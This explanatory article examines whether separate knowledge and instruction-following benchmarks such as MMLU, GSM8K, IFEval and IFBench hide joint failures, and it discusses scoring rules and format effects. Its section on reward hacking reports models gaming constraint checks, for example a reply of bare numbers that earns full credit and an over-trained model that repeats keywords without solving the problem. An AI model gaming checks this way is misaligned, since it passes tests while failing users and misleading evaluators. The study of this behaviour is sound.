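# Separate tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following in language models: does the split hide failures?

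## What do knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks measure?

A language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, one word or piece of a word at a time. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts, each with a rule for deciding whether an output passes. A model's score is usually the percentage of prompts it passes. The meaning of a score therefore depends on the rules, which differ a good deal.

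Developers tend to report two kinds of benchmark side by side. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks measure whether the model gets the content of an answer right. Instruction-following benchmarks measure whether it does what the prompt asks about the form or manner of the output, such as staying under a word limit. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of models, puts "general knowledge" and "instruction following" under separate headings, with different tests and scoring. There are practical reasons for this division, but good scores under both headings don't show whether a model can do both things at once.

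### Scoring the content of an answer

The best-known knowledge test is MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice material for real exams. One question from the professional medicine set describes a man who has had his thyroid removed because of cancer. During the operation the surgeons had to tie off several bleeding vessels in the left side of his neck, and afterwards his blood calcium is low. Damage to which vessel caused the findings? The options are:

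- (A) a branch of the costocervical trunk
- (B) a branch of the external carotid artery
- (C) a branch of the thyrocervical trunk
- (D) a tributary of the internal jugular vein

The right choice is C.

In the original procedure, the researchers end the prompt with "Answer:" and check how probable the model makes each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next thing to write. They count the most probable letter as the model's choice, so the model doesn't really write an answer. It passes if that letter is C. Blind guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The researchers put expert performance at roughly 90%, partly by educated guess.

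Most later tests let the model write out its answer. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a harder successor to MMLU, with 12,032 questions and up to ten options each, which makes lucky guesses rarer. The model explains its reasoning first, and a program then searches the text for a phrase of the form "answer is (C)". If that search and a second, similar one both find nothing, the program picks an option at random, so a model's formatting can affect its knowledge score. GPT-4o led in 2024 with 72.6%. By early 2026 the leading models scored above 87%, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*.

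The written explanation is called a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that leads to the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to get models to write these steps, and that doing so more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on a set of school mathematics problems. Chain of thought also gives a rough way to tell knowledge from reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that writing out the steps helped GPT-4o considerably on MMLU-Pro but tended to lower scores on the original MMLU, where most questions depend on recall.

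Developers train this habit into reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. The training relies largely on reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known example. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, learned from only two kinds of reward, one for a correct result and one for keeping to a set format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated).

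The school problems that Wei and colleagues used come from GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. She bakes 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. The test scores only the final number, so a model can pass with muddled arithmetic that happens to end in 6, or fail because of one slip at the end of a careful solution.

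*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva models, explicitly adopts the same rule and disregards the quality of the steps before the answer. The one small check available is reassuring. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which a model had reached the correct answer on GSM8K and found that only two had done so by coincidence.

Bad questions may cause more error than lucky answers. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems had serious flaws. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, cites a review that judged 42% of them invalid. The two counts presumably use different definitions of a bad question, but small differences between models near the top of this test deserve little weight.

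A program that checks a model's final answer needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. The simplest rule is exact match, where the output passes only if it equals the expected string after light clean-up. MATH, a harder set of 12,500 competition problems, uses this rule. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) have the model put its final answer inside a marked box so that the program can find it. The clean-up then ignores spaces, makes units optional, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number.

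### Scoring the form of an answer

Google's IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval) tests models on instructions that a short program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, call these verifiable instructions. They chose them to avoid relying on human graders, who are slow and expensive, or on a grading model, which might be biased or not good enough. The 25 types include word, sentence and paragraph counts, required and forbidden keywords, all capitals or all lower case, output in JSON (a structured data format), a given closing phrase, and no commas. Each checkable requirement on a response is a constraint.

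The benchmark has 541 prompts, each with at least one constraint. Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to simple requests such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked the results by hand. Most of the requests are for writing such as poems, blog posts and cover letters, which has no single right answer, but some do have one. One prompt closely resembles a GSM8K problem. Jennifer has 10 dollars, milk costs 3 dollars a gallon, and the model must work out how many gallons she can afford and explain its reasoning. Its reply must also include the word "remainder" and avoid the words "divide" and "answer".

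She can buy three gallons, with a dollar left over, but the checks cover only the three keywords. A model that writes "Jennifer can buy seven gallons, with no remainder." passes every check, even though the statement is false and explains nothing. The correct answer "Divide 10 by 3 and round down, so she can buy three gallons." fails twice, because it contains one forbidden word and lacks the required one. Another prompt in the set asks whether the moon landing was government propaganda and requires one of three fixed phrases in the reply, so "My answer is yes." and "My answer is no." both pass.

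Zhou and colleagues set out to measure compliance with checkable instructions, and their programs do measure it. The score is misleading only if someone reads it as the share of requests that the model handled well.

Since one prompt can contain several constraints, accuracy can be counted in two ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the percentage of all constraints that the model satisfied, and prompt-level accuracy is the percentage of prompts on which it satisfied every constraint. For example, one IFEval prompt asks for a travel itinerary of at least 164 words, entirely in capitals, with the letter c at least five times. A reply that meets the other two constraints but has only 150 words adds two successes to the instruction-level count and none to the prompt-level count. Prompt-level accuracy is therefore stricter. GPT-4 scored 83.57% by instruction and 76.89% by prompt, and the much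 weaker PaLM 2 S scored 55.76% and 43.07%.

Responses can also be scored strictly or loosely. Under the strict rule, the program checks the response as it stands. This fails some responses that followed the instruction. For example, a model may end an email with exactly the required sentence but put it in bold, and the asterisks used for bolding prevent a match. The loose rule also checks versions of the response with such markers, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and the last line removed, in every combination, and gives credit if any version passes. This sometimes passes responses that should fail, since removing a line can bring an overlong reply under its word limit. GPT-4 scored about two points higher under the loose rule than under the strict one.

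Published IFEval scores are not always calculated from these four figures in the same way. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, for instance, reports the average of all four. GPT-4's 2023 average is about 81%, though under strict scoring it followed every instruction in fewer than 77% of the prompts.

Newer tests of this kind have changed the constraints but still largely score only whether models follow them. LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions, asks models to summarise, simplify or otherwise rework recent newspaper articles under constraints borrowed from IFEval. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, say that they score these tasks "purely by their adherence to the instructions", so a summary that gets the news wrong loses no marks. After even quite small models had begun to score above 80% on IFEval, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced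 IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They suspected that developers had trained their models too closely on IFEval's 25 types of constraint, so they wrote 58 new ones. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. IFBench is still in use, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models for a wide public, lists it in *All evaluations*.

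The replies to the milk prompt above are invented, but *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports real cases like them on IFBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a recent and strong model, gave a substantive explanation when it received one of the requests on its own. When the prompt also demanded exactly five numbers in the response, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The benchmark's program counted five numbers and gave full credit.

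No short program can tell a good explanation from a bad one, so to show that the quality of the answer had dropped, Yoon and colleagues had other language models grade the responses from 1 to 10. The full explanation got 9.33 and the five numbers got 2.00. Grading by another model is now common for open-ended tasks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. White and colleagues avoid the method because such graders make mistakes and tend to favour long answers and their own. Biases of that sort are unlikely to explain the gap between 9.33 and 2.00, particularly as the shorter response contains no explanation at all.

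### One task that needs both

Suppose we add a sentence to the thyroid question from MMLU, telling the model to print the text of the correct option in capital letters. The question alone is the base task. Adding the instruction makes it a composed task, which is a prompt with two or more separately testable parts, all of which the model must get right to succeed. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, built a benchmark of such tasks. They score answers by exact match after removing stray spaces and quotation marks.

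The answer can be right or wrong, and the model can follow the instruction or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows an output for each and how it would be marked on content alone, on capitals alone, and by exact match on the whole output.

| Output | Answer | Instruction | Content check | Format check | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRANCH OF THE THYROCERVICAL TRUNK | right | followed | pass | pass | pass |
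| Branch of the thyrocervical trunk | right | not followed | pass | fail | fail |
| BRANCH OF THE EXTERNAL CAROTID ARTERY | wrong | followed | fail | pass | fail |
| Branch of the external carotid artery | wrong | not followed | fail | fail | fail |

Benchmarks like MMLU and GSM8K apply the content check, which passes the first two rows and fails the last two. Ignoring capitals does no harm on those benchmarks, because their prompts don't require them. A program like IFEval's applies the format check, which passes the first and third rows, so naming the wrong blood vessel in capitals scores the same as naming the right one in capitals.

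Of the three measures, only exact match on the composed task separates the first row from the others. The share of prompts in that row is the joint success rate. Exact match does not distinguish among the other three rows, so a model that cannot answer the anatomy question gets the same zero as one that answers correctly but not in capitals.

An evaluator who wants to keep all four rows apart has to run the content check and the format check on the same output and record the two results together. MathIF, a set of mathematics problems with added constraints, makes this possible. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026), which uses both MathIF and IFEval, notes that IFEval measures only instruction following, whereas MathIF also scores the mathematical answer. But if the evaluator averages each check separately and publishes only the two percentages, readers cannot tell from them how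 many outputs belonged in the first row.

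## Why are these capabilities tested separately, and what is the case for testing them together?

Knowledge and instruction following ended up in separate benchmarks mainly because researchers began to measure one several years before the other. There have since been better reasons for the split, but most of them are reasons to report two scores, which an evaluator can get from the same outputs.

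### How the split arose

When MMLU appeared in 2020, the largest language models had learned only to continue text. If the prompt was a single exam question, such a model might well continue with another question, as an exam paper would. Researchers put a few solved questions in the prompt to prevent this. They then only compared the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters, so it had no formatting instructions to follow.

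In instruction tuning, developers take a model that continues text and train it further on requests paired with suitable responses, often adding human judgements of which responses are better. The resulting models could attempt almost any request, which gave researchers something new to measure. At first, they had people or a strong model judge how good each response was overall. AlpacaEval, a popular test of this sort, uses a grading model to compare a model's responses to 805 requests with those of a reference model.

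An overall grade is a poor guide to whether a response did what the prompt asked. In *FollowBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had three human experts judge whether responses met every constraint in 100 sample cases. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time when its prompt laid out the constraints one by one. When GPT-4 marked each response out of ten for general quality, and the researchers counted anything above five as a pass, agreement fell to 67%. A different cut-off might have raised agreement, but the gap is wide.

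Their benchmark has 820 instructions, arranged in series that add one constraint at a time, up to five. A typical series begins with "Recommend 5 films to me", then requires the films to be Chinese, then requires a release date before 1990. The hard and soft satisfaction rates correspond to IFEval's prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. GPT-4's hard rate fell from 84.7% with one constraint to 61.9% with five, while its soft rate fell only to 72.3%. Some of the steeper fall is unavoidable, since the hard rate requires every constraint to be met and each added constraint is another chance to fail.

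Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One prompt requests ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions, such as whether each review is just one sentence long. The score is the decomposed requirements following ratio:

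$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of requirements in instruction $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the response meets requirement $j$ of that instruction and 0 otherwise. A set of reviews whose only fault is one overlong review contributes seven successes out of eight. GPT-4 met 89.4% of all requirements, but this isn't the percentage of requests it fully satisfied.

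Unlike IFEval, InFoBench covers content as well as form. One of its questions is whether the response provides a critique of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. But Qin and colleagues say they did not consider truthfulness, so a critique full of false claims about the painting could still get a yes.

LiveBench followed later in 2024, with instruction following as one of six categories. Its makers kept 16 of IFEval's 25 types of constraint and dropped those they thought real users wouldn't need.

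These capabilities are still scored separately. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses IFEval, IFBench and FollowBench to measure instruction following. The public data from Artificial Analysis list IFBench scores separately from scores for MMLU-Pro and other tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

Combining separate scores into one index doesn't test the capabilities together. LiveBench's overall score is the average of its six category scores. OpenAI's o1-preview led the late-2024 table with 64.7, an average that includes 74.6 for instruction following and 62.9 for mathematics. Those two scores come from different prompts, so the average doesn't show how often the model would solve a problem correctly while also keeping to a word limit.

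### Reasons for keeping the scores apart

Separate scores help developers find the cause of a failure. Pyatkin and colleagues broke down the results of Tülu 3, a small open model, by type of constraint. Before extra training, it satisfied 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints but only 7.0% of the IFBench constraints that concern individual words. A developer can see from this breakdown where to put the effort, but couldn't from a combined test that gave a single zero to a wrong answer in the wrong form.

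Short programs can also score form alone cheaply and objectively. Qin and colleagues put the price of expert grading at $1,416 for 50 instructions, with responses from five models. GPT-4 did the same grading for $19.40 and matched the experts on 89% of the questions. Joint testing adds the cost of judging whether the content is right. That cost is a serious obstacle for essays and travel plans, but much less of one for multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, where the correct answers already exist.

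Separate scores would be redundant if they always agreed, and they don't. Jiang and colleagues made this point in 2023 by setting their results beside published scores for overall quality (AlpacaEval), knowledge (MMLU) and reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles). Their own column shows how many levels in a row a model passes on average, starting from the first. Four of their eight models are enough to see the pattern:

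| Model | Following (levels) | Overall quality | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.9 | 86.3 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| WizardLM-13B | 2.2 | 89.2 | 52.7 | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.1 | – | 55.8 | 51.5 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 2.2 | 81.1 | 53.6 | 40.2 |

WizardLM-13B beats GPT-3.5 on overall quality but clearly trails it on instruction following, and by even more on knowledge. The grader's general impression is therefore the result that differs from the other two. Jiang and colleagues also say that Vicuna does better than LLaMA2 on knowledge and reasoning but struggles with instructions. For the 13B models, the claim about instructions is based on a difference of a tenth of a level, and Vicuna is slightly ahead on the paper's hard satisfaction rate (51.1% against 49.2%).

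A much starker example comes from Pyatkin and colleagues, who took a version of Qwen 2.5 trained only to continue text and then trained it only to follow constraints. It scored 53.7% on IFBench, where GPT-4.1 scored below 50%, but only 15.3% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They attribute its low scores outside IFBench to the lack of any other instruction tuning. No developer would release such a model as a general assistant, but it shows how far a model's ability to follow constraints can exceed its ability to solve math problems.

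Ordinary training choices can have a milder effect of the same kind. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares methods for picking a small, high-quality subset of the training examples. The selected subsets improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality but not on IFEval, where training on the full set worked better. A developer who looked only at the knowledge scores would have missed the weaker result on IFEval.

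### How closely do the scores move together?

White and colleagues calculated correlations between the LiveBench categories for 40 models. A correlation is 1 if the models' scores on two tests rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if there is no such relationship. Mathematics, coding and reasoning correlated with one another, as they expected. Instruction following correlated relatively weakly with every other category, which surprised them. In their table of leading models, o1-mini had the highest reasoning score (72.3) but scored only 65.4 on instruction following, while an experimental Gemini model scored 45.8 on reasoning and 80.1 on instruction following.

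*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. In Artificial Analysis results for 156 models on ten benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. IFBench's loading, or correlation with that factor, was 0.861, slightly higher than MMLU-Pro's 0.825.

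The common factor explains about 74% of the variation in IFBench scores, which is the square of the benchmark's loading. If MMLU-Pro and IFBench shared only this factor, their correlation would be the product of their loadings, about 0.71. So a model that does well on MMLU-Pro will probably do well on IFBench too, though there could be many exceptions.

It is less clear what the common factor represents. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that a dominant factor like this may largely reflect model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate across a group with a wide range of sizes, much as shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren. Kearns analysed the puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard and no instruction-following tests, but the same concern applies to any group of models that varied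 in size.

Size can't be the whole explanation, since LiveBench's 40 models also ranged from very small to very large, and their instruction-following scores still diverged from their scores in other categories. This may be because LiveBench's constraints came from IFEval, and many developers had trained their models specifically for IFEval. That would raise instruction-following scores without raising the others. IFBench used new constraints, so such training affected it less, at least at first.

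*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports a separate factor for instruction following, but the label fits only loosely. The benchmarks that define the factor most strongly are TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and SQuALITY, which tests summaries of stories. Neither was designed to test whether models follow constraints on the form of their answers.

All these correlations compare models' overall scores on whole benchmarks. They don't show whether a model still follows instructions while it works through a hard problem, or whether its reasoning stays correct when it must also follow strict instructions.

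### Reasons for testing both at once

People who use language models usually need a response to be right in both content and form. Suppose a shop's software sends product descriptions to a model and expects each price back in JSON. If the model finds the right price but adds an opening sentence, the software may be unable to read the reply. The shop may also sell at the wrong price without anyone noticing if the model returns that price in valid JSON. Even if the model scored high on MMLU-Pro and IFBench, the shop would not know how often to expect either error.

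Joint tests have existed for as long as separate ones. *FollowEval* (Jing, Jin and colleagues, 2023) has 200 short items in Chinese and English, each combining at least two elements, such as common-sense reasoning and a constraint on the response. A response must get every element right to count as correct. In one item, the model is told that a is greater than b and b is greater than c, and must say whether a is greater than c using only the word "correct" or "incorrect", so a right answer with an explanation attached fails.

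GPT-4 averaged 77.5% over three runs, while the human volunteers scored 100%, a striking gap on items that people find easy. A hand-written rule for each item makes the answers simple to score. But Jing and colleagues did not test the elements one at a time. GPT-4 may have lost marks because it had to handle two elements at once, or because it was bad at some of them, such as counting characters. An evaluator also needs separate scores to tell which explanation is right.

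A more awkward problem with joint testing is that some constraints make a good answer harder or even impossible to give, so a worse answer is partly the user's doing. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. A recipe that can use "the" and "add" only once each will be odd at best. They checked IFBench by hand to remove prompts where a model could not satisfy both the request and the constraint. But a constraint that can be satisfied can still make the prose worse. The fairest joint tests use constraints that leave the correct answer intact, such as printing it in capitals.

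Some recent benchmarks partly test these capabilities together. *LIFT* (2026) introduces a benchmark with constraints on content and constraints that apply to only part of a response, whereas the constraints in IFEval and IFBench apply to the whole response. Content constraints make it harder for an empty response to pass, but a response can meet them and still be wrong.

### Training for one score at a time

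A benchmark also influences what developers train for, and IFEval's constraints are unusually easy to train for because the program that checks a constraint can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had done this, and built IFBench to test it. IFBench attaches new constraints to 300 requests from real users. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the response.

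The leading models of mid-2025 scored far lower on IFBench than on IFEval, but the gap alone doesn't prove that they had learned IFEval's particular constraints instead of the general skill. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench, and a harder test would lower scores even for a model that had never seen IFEval's constraints.

Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained Tülu 3 on 29 types of constraint found in neither benchmark, plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types. Adding all 25 gave the best IFEval scores, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many were added. In another experiment, they changed only the numbers in the constraints between training and test, for example from limits of 20 to 40 sentences to limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way scored consistently lower on IFEval than models trained on the same range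 as the test. If a model had learned to respect sentence limits in general, changing the numbers should have little effect.

Training on constraints can also make responses worse in ways that an instruction-following score doesn't measure. The table shows Tülu 3 before the extra training, after training with rewards for constraints alone, and after training with a mixed reward. The mixed reward also used a second model, trained to predict human preferences. A response that satisfied constraints gained a point if this model rated it above 7 and lost half a point otherwise.

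| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewards for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Mixed reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Rewarding the model only for meeting constraints raised both instruction-following scores but cut the AlpacaEval score by more than a third. Knowledge and reasoning scores fell only slightly, with MMLU going from 68.7 to 66.4 and GSM8K from 84.3 to 83.2. A developer who checked only MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval would have seen a large gain in instruction following and small losses in the other two, but not the drop in AlpacaEval.

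Pyatkin and colleagues describe an over-trained model's response to a problem about a flower shop, which asked for the price cut that would maximise daily profit. The prompt also demanded at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections and several unrelated keywords, including "shoulder" and "interview". The model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over, and didn't attempt the problem. The constraints are absurd, but they don't prevent a correct solution.

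That is a single example, chosen to illustrate the problem. For a broader check, the researchers had GPT-4.1 grade responses to the IFEval and IFBench prompts without showing it the constraints, so the grade depended only on how well the response handled the underlying request. On both sets, the model scored higher before constraint training than after it.

The mixed reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the resulting loss in instruction following as slight, which is fair for IFEval but not for IFBench, where the gain shrank from 19 points to fewer than 5. They tested this version after 1,100 training steps, while a typical run lasted about 2,000, so longer training might have narrowed the difference. The preference model also rewards responses that people would probably like, which are not always correct. For a problem like the flower shop's, a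 developer could check the final answer directly and reward the model only when the answer was correct and the response met the constraints.

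## Do knowledge scores already depend on following instructions?

When Stanford researchers ran MMLU on Claude 3, the model replied in full sentences instead of following the single-letter format of the solved examples in the prompt. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that the team had to add the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." A model that ignored this instruction could lose marks for correct answers. The number of marks lost depends on how the evaluator converts the model's output into a choice of A, B, C or D.

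### Three ways to score a multiple-choice question

The original MMLU procedure compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, so the model can't make formatting errors, but it still has to connect the right answer with the right letter.

An evaluator can instead compare the probabilities of the options' texts. For the thyroid question, the evaluator checks how probable "a branch of the thyrocervical trunk" is as a continuation, compared with the other three options. Longer texts tend to be less probable because they contain more words, so evaluators correct for length. One version gives the model all the options first. The other, known as cloze scoring, gives it only the question and one option at a time, and the model usually scores lower this way than with letters.

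The third way, used in MMLU-Pro, is to search the model's written answer for a fixed pattern. A search for "answer is (C)" finds no match in "It must be C, the thyrocervical trunk."

Letter scoring avoids that problem, but the scores still depend on the layout of the question. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, made small changes to MMLU and re-ranked 11 open models after each one. Some models moved as many as eight places. Yi-6B ranked third under the usual letter scoring but fell to seventh or eighth when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols or used cloze scoring. Llama 2 7B normally scored 41.8%, but it scored 66.4% when the right answer was always A and 23.4%, worse than guessing, when it was always D. Slight changes to the prompt's wording, such as "Correct Answer:" for "Answer:", hardly affected the ranking.

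These models are now several generations old. Their scores partly reflected how well they handled the conventions of a multiple-choice exam, although none of them disobeyed an instruction.

### When a format slip counts as ignorance

Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions and writes 90% of its outputs in a form the program can read. If the two are independent, its score is

$$0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72$$

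or 72%. A reader who takes this as a measure of knowledge will put the missing eight points down to ignorance. A second model that knows only 75% of the answers but formats 98% of its outputs readably would score 73.5% and rank higher. Picking an option at random when the search fails, as MMLU-Pro's program does, barely helps. With ten options, one in ten of the unreadable outputs gets a mark by luck, which raises the first model's score from 72% to 73%.

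Real losses can be much larger. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scored six models' solutions to GSM8K problems in two ways. The strict method accepted only the words "The final answer is" followed immediately by the right number. The lenient method used another model, Claude 3 Haiku, to find the answer in the text. The last column shows the strict score as a percentage of the lenient one.

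| Model | Strict | Lenient | Strict ÷ lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.5 | 86.0 | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.9 | 55.7 | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.4 | 85.8 | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.7 | 75.5 | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.8 | 69.3 | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | 52.4 | 20% |

Llama 3 beats Gemini by 21 points under the strict method and loses to it by nearly 14 under the lenient one.

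The strict method rejects some outputs that follow the instructions. In one GSM8K problem, which asks how much Eliza earns in a week, the answer is 460 dollars. "The final answer is $460" fails because of the dollar sign, though most people would say it does what the prompt asked. A strict score therefore also depends on how many reasonable variations the evaluator thought of in advance.

Lenient parsing also makes mistakes, but fewer. In a test by Tam and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and human readers extracted the same answer from 293 of 300 outputs. The team used Claude 3 Haiku for the main experiments because it was cheaper, and its extracted answers often, but not always, matched GPT-4 Turbo's.

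### Does asking for JSON make the reasoning worse?

In the cases so far, the model had the right answer but failed to present it readably. A format could also make the model less likely to reach the right answer at all. Tam and colleagues tested this, and their paper started a dispute that is not fully settled.

The researchers gave models the same problems with different formatting requirements and averaged the results over nine versions of each prompt. In the main comparison, the model either reasoned in ordinary text or had to reply in JSON with one field for its reasoning and one for its answer. The table gives the GSM8K results for four models and the percentage of JSON outputs that the researchers' program couldn't read. The "predicted" column gives the score we would expect if unreadable outputs were the only problem, were counted as wrong, and were equally likely on every question.

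| Model | Text | JSON | Unreadable JSON | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 0.03% | 89.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 60.07% | 34.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 0.13% | 76.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 22.75% | 57.7 |

Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses. That is clearly true of GPT-3.5, which lost 27 points while producing almost no unreadable JSON. But unreadable outputs could account for 52 of the 63 points that Claude 3 Haiku lost, and 17 of Llama's 26.

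The wording of the request also affected scores a lot. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 74.7%, both close to their results in ordinary text. Llama's score recovered only to 64.7%.

Scores could also collapse in JSON mode, a setting that makes the model produce valid JSON. On Last Letter, a task where the model joins the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 scored 56.7% in ordinary text and 1.8% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues found that every JSON-mode output gave the answer before the reasoning, so the model lost the benefit of its chain of thought.

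Answering in JSON often improved accuracy when the task was to choose from a list. Given a patient's description, Gemini picked the right disease out of 49 options 41.6% of the time when answering in text, 60.3% when asked for JSON, and 84.9% in JSON mode.

The reply came from .txt, the company that develops Outlines. This is a software library for constrained decoding, which blocks any next piece of text that would break a required format. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, reran the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and found no loss:

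| Task | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt's main objection was that Tam and colleagues used different prompts for the two conditions. The JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields to fill in. Kurt wrote a new prompt that described the format and included a solved example.

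Kurt also rescored some of Tam and colleagues' recorded outputs for Last Letter. A strict pattern gave 35%, Claude 3 Haiku's reading gave 57%, and a handful of looser patterns, which accepted answers like "e-S-S-E" for ESSE, gave 61%. The score for the same outputs varied by 26 points depending on the scoring method.

The company has an obvious interest in the result, and Kurt tested only one model. The four-point gain on Last Letter is six of 150 questions, which is weak evidence that constrained decoding improves accuracy. The reply is more convincing on the narrower point that a good prompt can remove most of the loss. But developers write bad prompts, and Tam and colleagues' results show how much those can lower scores.

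### What the 2026 measurements add

The early experiments often changed the prompt and the decoding method together. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two. They tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems, in ordinary text and in four formats including JSON. In some runs they only asked for the format, and in others they also enforced it with constrained decoding.

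All six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost accuracy on average. Requesting JSON alone lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three of the four closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost nothing on average from the request. The open models recovered most of the loss when they solved the problem in ordinary text first and converted the answer in a second step, so they evidently could solve many of the problems they failed in JSON.

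Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that enforcement by itself does no harm. They give a proof for the moment when the model has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer. Suppose it has a 60% chance of writing the right answer readably, a 20% chance of writing a wrong one readably, and a 20% chance of writing something unreadable. If we block the unreadable outputs and scale up the rest, the chance of a right answer rises to 60/80, or 75%. In general,

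$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*)$$

where $P(Y^*)$ is the chance of the right answer without enforcement, $P_C(Y^*)$ is the chance with it, and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the permitted continuations at step $t$ of the right answer. Since no $Z_t$ is greater than 1, enforcement can't lower the chance of success, provided the format permits the right answer.

The proof treats the reasoning as fixed. If the model must also reason inside the JSON, enforcement can change the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that it could then help or hurt. In their experiments with eleven open models, enforcement generally matched or beat free writing when the prompt and the expected format were the same. But some of that gain came from extra information about the answer. On Last Letter, for example, the decoder allowed only four-letter answers.

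The two papers disagree about enforcement partly because they score unreadable answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer as wrong if their program can't extract it, so enforcement can raise scores just by making answers readable. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning alone. When an output wasn't valid, they searched it for the answer anyway, and for mathematics they had a model judge whether the answer was right. They switched to the judge because pattern searches had missed right answers inside the formatting and so exaggerated the loss.

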